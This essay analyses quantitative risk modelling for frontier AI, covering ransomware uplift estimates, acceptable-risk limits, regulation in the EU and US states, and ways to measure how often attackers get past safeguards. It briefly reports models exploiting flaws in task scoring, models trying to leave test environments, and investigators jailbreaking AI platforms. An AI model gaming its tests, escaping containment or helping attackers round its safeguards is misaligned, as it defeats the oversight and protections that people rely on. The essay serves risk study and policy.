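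The hardest test of a risk model is whether it would have predicted later events from earlier data. Jackson and colleagues mention two attacks that Anthropic reported in 2025. In one, a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent to steal data from 17 organisations in a month and demanded up to $500,000. In the other, hackers backed by the Chinese state had AI carry out 80–90% of the tactical work in a spying campaign against government agencies and technology companies.

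The first attack fits the estimates of Murray and colleagues quite well. In their scenario of data theft by one to three criminals, the AI of late 2025 greatly increased the number of attacks but not each attack's chance of success. The second attack, the spying campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025, fits badly. From simulations run in October, Murray and colleagues had estimated that AI would slightly hinder the most capable state hackers. One campaign does not prove that AI increased the total damage from espionage, and their scenario involved a different method, malware that keeps rewriting itself. But the campaign is a reason to trust the estimated fall even less.

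The scenarios are too narrow to show up in total losses, which would otherwise be a better test than individual cases. The baseline in the ransomware scenario is about 128 successful attacks a year. Murray and colleagues cite a count of about 2,500 ransomware attacks worldwide in the first quarter of 2025, or 10,000 a year at the same rate. If AI doubled the attacks in the scenario, the worldwide total would rise by just over 1%. Monthly totals already vary between about 600 and 800, so to see the change, researchers would need records that separated victims by size and attacks by method.

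Costs vary even more. In the Sophos surveys, the average cost of recovering from a ransomware attack fell from $2.83 million in 2024 to $1.53 million in 2025, across companies of all sizes. If AI had raised the cost of each attack by a third in that year, no one could have detected the increase from these averages. Jackson and colleagues also warn that security companies may overstate threats to sell their products, and the baseline relies heavily on surveys and reports from such companies.

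The estimates for the saturated level are forecasts that can be tested once an AI can reliably do the hardest tasks on both benchmarks. Losses would be a fair test only if criminals could use that AI freely, as the forecasts assume. But companies may restrict access, as OpenAI did with Astra. If losses stayed flat after such an AI was released, the forecast might be wrong, or the safeguards might be working. To tell which, researchers would need to know how many criminals had got past the safeguards.

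## Who should decide how much risk is acceptable

Even a perfect risk estimate would not settle whether a company should release a model. If an analyst could prove that a model would add exactly $50 million a year to ransomware losses, somebody would still have to judge whether its benefits were worth that.

### The judgement inside every threshold

Raman and colleagues observe that a capability threshold implicitly sets how much risk a company will tolerate. In the earlier example of biological attacks, a company that moved its threshold from a test score of 60% to 80% would raise the yearly risk it accepted from 0.15% to 0.24%, but only the test scores would appear in its framework.

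A risk threshold makes the acceptable level of risk explicit, but someone still has to choose that level. Koessler and colleagues found that regulators in other industries set limits by looking at the risks people accept in ordinary activities such as driving, copying limits from elsewhere, or weighing costs against benefits. Most seem to copy, but existing limits vary widely. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the acceptable likelihood ranges from 1 in a million a year to 1 in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country.

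Weighing risks against benefits is harder. Maritime regulators worked out how much benefit to society would justify the risk of one death, drawing on figures from aviation and using company revenue to measure benefit. Revenue would be a poor measure for AI, because a scientific advance may be worth far more to society than the developer earns from it.

### Companies, regulators or nobody yet

One argument for letting companies set the acceptable level of risk is that they know their systems best. California's frontier AI law partly reflects this view. According to Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, it lets companies design their own risk management because they hold much of the technical expertise, and it requires government bodies to verify their claims. Companies can also revise their rules within weeks of discovering a new capability, which legislatures can rarely do.

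Companies know only part of what determines the risk. Koessler and colleagues point out that companies understand what their models can do and how customers use them, while governments have intelligence about attackers and society's weak points. They also think regulators have more legitimacy and better incentives to set the acceptable level of risk, because the harm would fall largely on people outside the company. For example, someone killed in an attack planned with an AI model had no say in the model's release and may never have used it.

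Many campaigners agree. In a September letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organisations, including Consumer Reports, asked Congress to have the government, "not AI companies", set binding safety standards. Anthropic has also moved in this direction, proposing in its *Policy on the AI Exponential* that governments be given legal authority to block dangerous deployments.

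Regulators have their own biases. The officials who commissioned the first big study of reactor safety wanted to reassure the public. A regulator may also be too cautious, because voters will blame it for a disaster but probably not for a five-year delay to a new medicine.

Others think it is too early for anyone to set a number. In comments on a proposed federal framework, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) warned that the framework's main requirements, including severe-risk evaluations and outside audits, relied on methods that did not yet exist and would take years to build. The ransomware study shows the difficulty, because its two panels' estimates sometimes differed more than tenfold. If one panel expected $30 million a year in damage and the other $300 million, a $100 million limit would allow or forbid the release depending on which panel the regulator had hired.

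Whoever sets a limit must also decide how to treat uncertainty in the risk estimate. Suppose the mean estimate of a model's added damage is $60 million a year, but the top of the plausible range is $400 million. The model meets a $100 million limit if the rule uses the mean, but fails if the rule uses the top of the range. Raman and colleagues suggest that when the range overlaps the limit, researchers should gather more data to narrow the range. They want "good, not perfect" thresholds that err on the side of safety.

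Koessler and colleagues argue against waiting to state how much risk is acceptable, because companies already decide this every time they release a model. A company might accept a 0.01% increase in the chance that someone obtains a biological weapon, even if no one there has calculated it. Poor estimates are a good reason to avoid basing release decisions automatically on a number, but a weaker reason to leave the number unstated, because people outside the company then cannot object to it.

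Some politicians would accept no risk from the most powerful systems. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw AI "too powerful for humans to control".

### Whether a published limit licenses harm

Anthropic shared a draft bill with members of Congress that set a threshold for blocking AI models. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the government could block a model only if there was a foreseeable risk that it would soon do over $1 billion of damage, or kill or badly hurt more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyber attack or a model escaping its developer's control, and the Department of Commerce would have to ask a federal judge to halt the model. After Politico obtained the draft, critics quoted in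 Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) said it allowed too much harm and let technology firms dictate acceptable body counts.

The usual reply to critics of Anthropic's draft doesn't fully answer them. The reply is that refusing to publish a number doesn't save anyone, since a government that blocks models case by case also lets some harm through, and the public can't see how much. But the draft's figures limit the government rather than the company, so the government could not use the bill to stop a model that seemed likely to kill 40 people. The figures also leave out likelihood, so a court would have to decide whether a 1 in 10,000 chance of 51 deaths counted as a "foreseeable" risk.

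A company can be required to reduce risk further even when it is within the limit. Many industries use two limits, an upper one that nobody may exceed and a lower one below which no further action is necessary. Between them, a company must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. British regulators call this making the risk "as low as reasonably practicable". Suppose an AI company may never add more than $100 million a year in expected damage, and its new model would add $70 million. If a $5 million filter would prevent $20 million of that damage, the company must install it even though the model is within the upper limit. Critics say this rule is vague and can stifle innovation.

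Keeping companies liable for harm also helps. Under legislation that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in November, companies that met the new safety requirements could still be sued for damage they caused, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

### Equal averages, different disasters

The choice of measure can matter as much as the choice of number. Suppose criminals use one AI model for many small frauds, while another model creates a small chance of a catastrophe:

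| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Type of harm | 1,000 frauds a year, costing $100,000 each | A 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a $100 billion disaster |
| Expected yearly loss | $100 million | $100 million |
| Chance of losing more than $1 billion in a year | Practically zero | 0.1% |
| Chance of no loss in ten years | Practically zero | 99% |

A limit on expected loss does not distinguish between the two models. If the limit were instead a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of losing more than $1 billion, Model A would pass easily and Model B would exceed it tenfold. If a regulator judged models by their record over the past few years, Model B would probably look perfect.

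There are good reasons to be stricter with Model B. Fraud victims can insure themselves, and the developer can see the losses and improve its safeguards. A $100 billion disaster could come without warning and do damage that money can't repair. But a fraud victim loses just as much however many other people lose money that year, and a regulator who focuses on catastrophes may neglect harm that is certain to happen.

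Dutch nuclear regulators have put their aversion to large accidents into a formula. The yearly probability of an accident that kills 10 × N people must not exceed:

1 in 100,000 ÷ N²

An accident that kills 10 people may therefore have a probability of at most 1 in 100,000, and one that kills 1,000 people (N = 100) at most 1 in a billion. The rule requires an accident that kills 100 times as many people to be 10,000 times rarer, though 100 times rarer would be enough if the regulators cared only about expected deaths.

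Model B also shows why a company's incentives are worse for catastrophes. Suppose its developer has $20 billion in assets. It can't pay more than that, so its expected loss is at most $20 million a year (0.001 × $20 billion), while society's is $100 million. A safeguard that removed the danger for $50 million a year would be well worth the money to society, but the company would lose money by buying it. Model A's developer could afford to compensate every victim, so a court could make it bear the full cost.

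### One model's risk and everyone's

A company could limit either the risk its own model adds or the total risk from all available models. The two risks can be very different once rivals have released similar models.

Suppose ransomware costs victims $100 million a year without AI. One company releases a capable model, and the damage rises to $200 million. Five rivals then release similar models. Most gangs already have the help they need, so each of these models adds only $2 million, and the total reaches $210 million. If each model is allowed to add at most $10 million a year, the five later models all pass. The first company can now argue that its model passes too, because if it were withdrawn, the gangs would switch to a rival's model. By that reasoning, all six models are within the limit, although together they add $110 million a year.

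Lawyers often ask whether harm would have happened "but for" the defendant's action, and Koessler and colleagues suggest this test as a minimum for deciding which harms count against a model. In the example, this test would excuse all six companies, because most of the attacks would have happened even if any one of the models had been unavailable. They also warn about letting companies count the risk they expect from competitors' future models. Each company might then behave recklessly partly because it expected the others to.

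Raman and colleagues call comparison with rivals' models a "slippery slope", especially for open weights. A rival that offers its model only through an API can withdraw it, and the danger may then fall again, but a company can't recall weights it has published. A company that justifies releasing open weights by pointing to a rival's API could therefore make a temporary risk permanent.

A limit on total risk avoids these problems, but if five careless companies have already used it up, a careful sixth can't release anything, even though its model would add little danger and might be useful. A single company also can't keep the total within the limit. Only a government, or several governments together, can make all six adopt the safeguards that would prevent most of the $110 million.

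### European rules on acceptable risk

The European Union comes closest to requiring the kind of risk assessment that critics of capability thresholds want. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025.

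The Code's chapter on safety and security asks developers to model how each risk could lead to harm, then estimate the probability and severity of that harm in numbers, ranges or words. For the main risks, such as cyber attacks and loss of control, developers must also define measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one above the model's current level. They may add risk estimates to these definitions. They must explain why their tiers keep the risk acceptable, allow a safety margin, and go ahead only if they judge the risk acceptable.

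The Code requires measurable capability thresholds and some form of risk estimate, but lets developers decide how much risk is acceptable. A company could meet the estimate requirement by calling a risk "moderate". METR (2025) published a template based mainly on the Code's Safety and Security chapter to help companies write their frameworks, but said it did not believe the template reduced risks to acceptable levels.

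Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models. It can demand documents, run its own tests on a model, and require a developer to restrict or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can challenge a company's claim that a risk is acceptable, but it has no official figure to compare the risk with.

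### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they define and assess thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The law does not require the thresholds to be measurable, although some papers say it does. A developer can define a threshold with a word such as "meaningful" and still comply, as long as it publishes its approach and follows it.

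California's law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Anthropic's draft bill used the same figures. In California, these figures determine which dangers a company must address, but the law sets no limit on how likely such an incident may be.

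New York came closer to setting a limit. The RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in 2025, would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this ban and brought the act closer to California's law. The amended act takes effect in January 2027. Illinois followed in 2026 with a law that adds outside audits. An auditor can check whether a company kept its promises, but has no risk limit to check against if the company never committed to one.

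CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules, found that the strictest state proposals failed, while more modest ones that mirrored companies' existing practice became law. ARI goes further and claims that no law or proposal requires a developer's safety practices to address the risks adequately. That is a fair description of the state laws, but it is too sweeping if it includes Europe, where a company that follows the Code must judge the risk acceptable before it proceeds.

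California may change its approach. In November, a panel convened by Governor Gavin Newsom recommended that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The panel also wanted the state to have the power to shut down dangerous models in an emergency.

The panel also tried to make auditors more independent. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) quotes Rif Saurous of METR, who told state senators that auditors were "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies. An auditor who depends on a company for future work has a reason to be lenient about which risks count as acceptable. The panel suggested that the state should license auditors and consider assigning them to companies itself.

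### Washington's unpublished criteria

The US federal government has delayed models without saying how much risk it will accept. In Executive Order 14409, signed in June 2026, President Trump told agencies to create a framework for developers to give the government access to their models for up to 30 days before release. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* notes that the order explicitly does not authorise compulsory licensing.

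In practice, companies had little choice. An export control order shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days, and OpenAI limited access to GPT-5.6 for two weeks (De Mooy, 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*). The White House decided to keep the review framework secret. In an August blueprint, ARI (2026) said the administration was regularly preventing releases on "unspecified criteria", and the nonprofit Protect Democracy has sued to obtain the framework, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

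Keeping the tests secret has some justification, because publishing them could show attackers what to look for and help developers train their models to pass. But De Mooy points out that export rules for encryption have long stated the key length at which controls apply, while the government's assessment methods have remained classified. The government could likewise publish the capabilities that lead to a review and keep the tests secret. She also wants a fixed deadline after which a company may release its model unless officials give a legal reason to stop it.

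A bill that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in November would make reviews compulsory. The National Security Agency would have 30 days to examine a model, extendable by another 30, and the developer would generally have to follow its recommendations before deployment. If the government missed the deadline, the developer could deploy the model anyway. This would protect companies from indefinite delay, but a model too complicated to assess in 60 days could reach the public with its risk unknown.

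The FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would require the largest developers to hire a licensed private organisation to judge whether their safeguards "achieve acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", according to a summary from Rep. Trahan's office (2026). Unless the government defined "acceptable", these organisations would set the level themselves, and two of them could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

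The bill could also affect which government decides how much risk is acceptable. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the original text would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in areas such as audits and incident reports. According to a summary Trahan released in November, states could instead keep stricter laws.

For now, companies' main federal commitments are voluntary. In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Amodei welcomed the accord but argued that one company breaking its promises would be enough to endanger the public. His November proposal would let the government block a model's training or use if its capabilities passed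 certain limits and its safeguards had not improved to match.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), another November proposal, would have the government define those limits. Within six months, federal scientists and security and health agencies would publish a scale of AI hazard levels, with required safeguards for each. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyber attacks and loss of control, and the agencies would test it against real incidents. Federal examiners working inside the companies would check that each model had the safeguards required for its level. The proposal bases its scale on the categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs.

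Having agencies set the scale would prevent a company from choosing a lenient threshold for itself, and all developers would face the same rules. But the scale would classify hazards rather than risks, so it would still be a set of capability thresholds, set by agencies instead of companies. To choose the safeguards for each level, the agencies would have to decide how much risk could remain with those safeguards in place, but under the proposal they would not have to publish that figure.

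## What quantitative assessment needs in order to mature

A government that published a limit on risk would also need estimates good enough to compare with it. In an April 2026 review of each stage of frontier AI risk management, Ziosi and colleagues sort the field's open problems by cause: scientists have not agreed on an answer, AI companies' habits conflict with established standards, or experts agree on what to do but companies don't do it. As an example of the last, standards call for organisations to consider foreseeable misuse of their products, but most AI companies do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. More research could show what a benchmark score implies about the number of ransomware gangs, but it won't produce those lists.

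Ziosi and colleagues say who is best placed to work on each problem but deliberately propose no solutions. The known weaknesses of quantitative risk models are specific enough to turn into requirements.

### Records of attacks that failed

To estimate how often attacks succeed, an analyst needs to know how many fail, but public records mostly cover successes. Thirty break-ins in a year among an insurer's clients would mean a success rate of 10% if gangs made 300 attempts, but 1% if they made 3,000.

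Records of failed attacks would also help show how AI changes crime. If break-ins double to 60 and attempts double too, criminals are attacking more often. If attempts stay the same, the attacks have become more effective, and defenders should look for the step where criminals have improved.

Organisations that pool their records must agree on what counts as an attempt. Murray and colleagues distinguish an attack on one target from a campaign that may reach thousands of targets. A criminal who sends 1,000 phishing emails and gets into two firms has a success rate of 0.2% per email, but the campaign has succeeded.

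Near misses can help a company estimate the risk of an accident that has not happened yet. For example, models under test might try to leave their closed environment 60 times in a year, with the last barrier stopping them every time. If separate tests show that this barrier fails 2% of the time, the company should expect about 1.2 escapes a year (60 × 0.02).

Much of the best data is private. Murray and colleagues suggest using records like those of Google's threat intelligence teams, which other researchers have used to study real attempts to use AI in cyber attacks. SaferAI is working on adding incident trackers to its risk models. The records will be good enough when two teams, working separately, can use them to estimate the same baseline and get similar answers. At present, changing the source for one quantity can nearly triple the ransomware baseline.

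### Tests of a single step

Some experts told Murray and colleagues that the tasks in the two hacking benchmarks had little to do with the steps they were estimating. SaferAI now wants to add attacks on simulated networks and analysis of the transcripts that AI models produce as they work.

Controlled uplift studies would give more direct evidence, and a study of one step needs far fewer volunteers than a study of a whole task. The laboratory trial of novices would have needed about 2,200 people to be likely to detect a 50% relative increase in their low success rate. Fewer than 120 people would be enough to detect the same relative increase at a single step, if AI raised success there from 50% to 75%.

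Nobody can run a realistic study of this kind on a leading state's hackers, or any study on a model that doesn't exist yet. The studies may therefore be most useful for checking cheaper tests. If models with higher benchmark scores also give volunteers more help in one study after another, an analyst can rely on the benchmark alone for the next model. Touzet and colleagues list this link between laboratory tests and real-world risk among their research priorities.

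Biological testing is moving in the same direction. *2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) describes how SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, is shifting from testing whether a model knows biology to testing whether it meaningfully expands people's ability to do harm.

Tests also need to separate different kinds of help. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) measured one model's help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. The results were most worrying for radiological threats and least worrying for biological ones. For chemical threats, the model gave no measurable scientific help. However, its help with the practical side of existing plans came close to the level the researchers treated as material, which a test of scientific help alone would have missed.

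Independent results are becoming easier to find. In December, the security company Gray Swan (2026) launched a public tracker of 17 benchmarks covering dangerous capabilities, safeguards and the behaviour of AI agents. Gray Swan funds these tests itself and lets others reuse the results, although it also does private testing for AI companies. In one test, the models that cheated least exploited flaws in the task or its scoring 0.7% to 9.5% of the time. An analyst could use such a rate in a risk model of accidents, but a test built to expose cheating may not show how often it happens in ordinary work.

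Using more benchmarks also means asking experts more questions. With one benchmark at five levels, an expert gives five estimates of each quantity. With two such benchmarks for the same quantity, there are 25 combinations, so ten quantities would require 250 estimates instead of 50. Murray and colleagues suggest reducing this number by adding an intermediate quantity. For example, an analyst could work out a model's general hacking skill from all the benchmarks and ask the experts only about different levels of that skill.

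### The cost of expert panels

SaferAI spent about $10,000 and eight weeks on the one scenario for which human experts provided estimates. Panels for all nine scenarios would cost about $90,000, which a large AI company could easily afford, but finding the experts would be harder. Most of the people whom Murray and colleagues approached did not take part, and at the same participation rate, filling nine separate panels would mean approaching 387 specialists. A single panel assessing the scenarios one after another would need 72 weeks.

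The 2026 workshop report *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* also found a shortage of people who understand both AI development and the relevant danger. Better pay might attract more of them. Even if SaferAI had spent the whole $10,000 on its nine experts, each would have received only about $1,100 for two rounds of 50 estimates with written reasons.

The experts' ranges also need to be reliable. In calibration training, people practise on questions with known answers and find out how often their ranges contained the answer. If an expert gives 20 ranges and is 80% confident in each, about 16 should contain the true answer. If only ten do, the expert is overconfident and can learn to give wider ranges. SaferAI wants to try this training, and Anterola and colleagues consider it especially important for biological risk, where experts have few past incidents to guide them.

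Murray and colleagues measured how confident experts were when they disagreed with the group, but not how often they were right, so the whole panel could have been far from the truth. A better test would use questions about cyber crime whose answers will be known within a few months. Analysts could then give more weight to the experts with the best records, instead of weighting every expert equally as they do now.

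### When a language model could replace an expert

Language models could produce thousands of estimates at little cost, and Murray and colleagues point out that the models would be useful even if they only matched human experts. But researchers have compared a panel of experts simulated by a language model with a human panel in only one scenario, where the simulated experts gave much lower estimates of quantities. If the simulated experts' estimates were 70% too low in every scenario, an analyst could correct them by multiplying by 3.3. Researchers would need human panels for several more scenarios to find out whether the error is that consistent.

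Agreement with people's estimates is not enough to validate a language model's estimates, because people may be wrong too. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* describes AutoElicit, which uses a language model to supply starting estimates for a statistical model. Its designers tested it on structured tasks such as clinical classification, where the questions are much clearer than those about AI risk. ForecastBench compares the forecasts of people and AI systems but does not yet cover the technical questions that matter most for AI risk.

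A fair trial of the language model could use 100 questions about cyber crime whose answers appear only after its training has ended, so that it can't have memorised them. The model could take over similar questions from the human panel if its 80% ranges contained about 80 of the answers and its best guesses were as close as the panel's, but not if the ranges contained only 45. Its estimates should also never fall when the AI in the question becomes more capable, as some did in the first study.

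Simulating experts with several language models instead of five versions of one would make it less likely that they all share the same mistakes. It would also reduce the conflict of interest that arises when an AI company uses its own model to estimate how dangerous its products are.

### Defenders and linked quantities

A risk model that includes defenders needs to account for how quickly each side adopts AI. In a simple case, a new AI model adds $10 million a month in damage from when gangs start using it until their victims' defences catch up. If gangs start one month after release and defences catch up after three, the added damage is $20 million. If defences take a year, it is $110 million. SaferAI expects operators of small power or water systems, for example, to adopt AI more slowly than attackers.

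An analyst could estimate these delays from past software flaws by comparing when the first attacks occurred with when most firms had installed the fix. The risk model should also allow for the possibility that AI reduces total damage. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) tells companies to weigh the benefits to defenders, since many cyber capabilities are useful to both attackers and defenders.

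Modelling how the quantities depend on each other requires still more estimates. Statisticians can use a copula, a function that describes how strongly uncertain quantities rise and fall together, but this takes at least one estimate for each pair. The nine steps of the ransomware attack and the other three quantities make 66 pairs, more than the 50 estimates each expert already gives in a round. Combining the steps into one chance of success would leave four main quantities and only six pairs. A good first check would be whether the linked model reproduces past changes, such as new gangs appearing after ransoms rose.

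Jackson and colleagues note that analysts already use Bayesian networks where data are scarce, for instance in shipping and the chemical industry. Ecologists have used them to turn experts' judgements into risk estimates without field data. These examples show that analysts can build a network with little data, but not that its estimates are accurate.

### Whether a jailbreak rating could fill the gap

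The ransomware model also lacks a figure for *q*, the chance that a gang gets full use of an AI model despite its safeguards. Techniques for getting round safeguards are called jailbreaks, and in November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum published a draft scale for rating those that help with cyber attacks. Anthropic had published an early draft of its own scale in July.

According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the Forum's draft has four scores, each from zero to three:

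- how much capability the jailbreak gives an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little skill and effort it takes to use
- how easy it is to find.

Raters combine these scores into an overall rating from low to critical. The score for added capability matters most, because a jailbreak that offers nothing beyond existing tools cannot rate highly. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the scale before then.

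The rating cannot supply *q* directly, because it applies to one known jailbreak, whereas *q* depends on all the jailbreaks attackers can find and on account monitoring and identity checks. The scores are also ranks rather than probabilities, so a jailbreak that scores 2 for ease of discovery will not necessarily reach twice as many gangs as one that scores 1. Because the scale compares each jailbreak with the tools available at the time, a score may fall as other tools improve, even if just as many gangs get past the safeguards.

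The scale could still serve as a risk indicator. Experts could estimate what share of gangs would use a jailbreak with given scores, and companies could check those estimates against their records of misuse. They would also need to know how long each jailbreak works. If attackers find three serious jailbreaks a year and the company closes each after ten days, attackers have access for at most 30 days, or 8% of the year. If the company takes another 60 days to notice each one, they have access for up to 210 days, or 58%. Even 8% could be enough for a gang that can wait for a jailbreak and needs the AI model for only a few days.

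A measured cost of defeating safeguards would be easier to use than a rank, because an analyst could compare it with an attacker's budget. For example, a cost of $10,000 might stop a lone amateur but not a gang that takes $2.1 million a year in ransoms. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, found that this cost varied more than a hundredfold between AI models.

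Direct trials would be better still, if they were large enough. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that investigators from the US Government Accountability Office got past the safeguards of four AI platforms, each in under 12 hours of testing. Even investigators who succeeded only half the time would have a 6% chance of getting past all four. The office acknowledged that it had run too few trials for statistical significance or to compare the platforms.

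A company could instead recruit 100 testers with the skills, time and budget of the gang in the scenario, and leave its monitoring switched on. If 30 of them got full access, *q* would be about 30%, with a 95% range of roughly 20% to 40%. In the earlier ransomware example, where full access added $102 million in damage a year, about $20 million to $41 million of that would remain with safeguards in place. That would be precise enough for most purposes, provided the testers resembled real gangs. In 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum were working on ways to measure how well safeguards work.

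### Biological weapons and loss of control

SaferAI is now applying its method to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. For biological risk, Anterola and colleagues recommend the same combination of expert panels and simulation, but the panels would have to provide most of the evidence. The panels would need people who can judge what a test score means in practice, biological weapons specialists who can judge whether a scenario is realistic, and people who work on defence against such weapons.

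With so little data, errors can compound quickly. If a scenario has five stages and each estimate could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the result could be wrong by a factor of about 12 if the errors are independent, or 243 if they are all in the same direction.

GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* shows that a first estimate is possible. It converts results from biological tests into estimates of risk, using past cases, experts' judgements and the frequency of comparable events. It also prints the author's low, middle and high estimates beside the reviewers' typical answers, so readers can see where they disagree. A more mature version would have several panels make their estimates separately. If their ranges did not overlap, the method would not yet be ready to support a limit on biological risk.

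SaferAI is taking a more qualitative approach to loss of control. Cyber attacks are messy, but analysts can use the catalogue of attackers' methods to trace plausible paths to harm. Loss of control has no comparable catalogue, no record of past catastrophes and a baseline risk of zero. Analysts can still count some things, such as how often models try to leave a test environment and how often monitors catch them. These counts can help identify weak barriers, but they don't give a probability of catastrophe.

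### Who maintains the estimates

If each company chose its own scenarios, their totals would not be comparable. A shared library of scenarios would let every company estimate the same attacks and would help prevent double counting. For instance, the password theft scenario includes damage from ransomware gangs that later use the passwords. If a ransomware scenario also covers $30 million of that damage, adding the two totals overstates the harm by $30 million. Murray and colleagues suggest connecting such risk models so that the output of one becomes the input of the next.

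Parts of such a library exist. SaferAI has published one complete baseline and promised to release all nine risk models in full. It has also begun working with AI safety institutes and the European Commission to help organisations build their own. Ziosi and colleagues maintain an online collection, but it lists open problems rather than scenarios.

Touzet and colleagues describe a division of work in which developers build the risk models, independent experts audit them, and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance. Auditors should make their own estimates before they see the developer's. Murray and colleagues worry that the experts who reviewed their finished baselines may have stayed too close to the figures they were shown. They suggest having several experts build separate versions and then reconcile them, although this would cost more.

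The estimates also need an expiry date. An organisation could update them every six months, or sooner if a major incident occurs or a new AI model completes every task in a benchmark. Each update should list what changed and why, so that a reviewer can tell new evidence from a convenient change of assumption.

Finally, the company needs a rule, fixed in advance, for how an estimate will change its decision. With a limit of $100 million a year in added damage, the rule could be:

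- if the top of the range is below $100 million, the estimate is no obstacle to release
- if the mean is above $100 million, the company must add safeguards
- in any other case, the company releases the model only to a small group while it studies the most uncertain quantity.

A model with a mean of $60 million and a top estimate of $400 million would go to the small group. The rule is clear enough if an outsider can use it and the published estimate to predict what the company will do.

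### Which uses can come first

Analysts can already use risk models to find missing tests, because this does not require an accurate estimate of total risk. The first nine models showed that there was no benchmark for persuasion. They also suggested that AI helps attackers most with getting into a network, running their software there and carrying out the final damaging step. These estimates came mainly from simulated experts and varied between scenarios, but they are a reasonable guide to which tests to build next.

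Ranking safeguards within one scenario is also defensible now, because an error in the baseline affects all of them equally. Comparing different crimes is less reliable. If the estimate for ransomware is three times too low and the one for email fraud is three times too high, the ratio between them is wrong by a factor of nine.

The next step is to publish forecasts and check them. A test could use 20 independent forecasts about common crimes, each with a 90% range. If the ranges are sound, there is a 96% chance that at least 16 will contain the true figure. If the ranges are so narrow that each has only a 60% chance of containing it, that chance falls to about 5%. With one forecast a year for each of nine scenarios, the test would take about three years. During that time, a company could reasonably respond to a high estimate by running more tests or limiting access, because a false alarm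 would then do much less harm than one that led it to cancel a release.

Companies should not base release decisions on absolute risk estimates until the forecasts have been tested against real outcomes and the company has measured how often attackers get past its safeguards. Even then, the estimates would be suitable only for harms that occur often enough to check the forecasts. A good record on ransomware would be weak evidence that the same method works for a biological attack, so companies would still need capability thresholds and wide safety margins for the rarest disasters.
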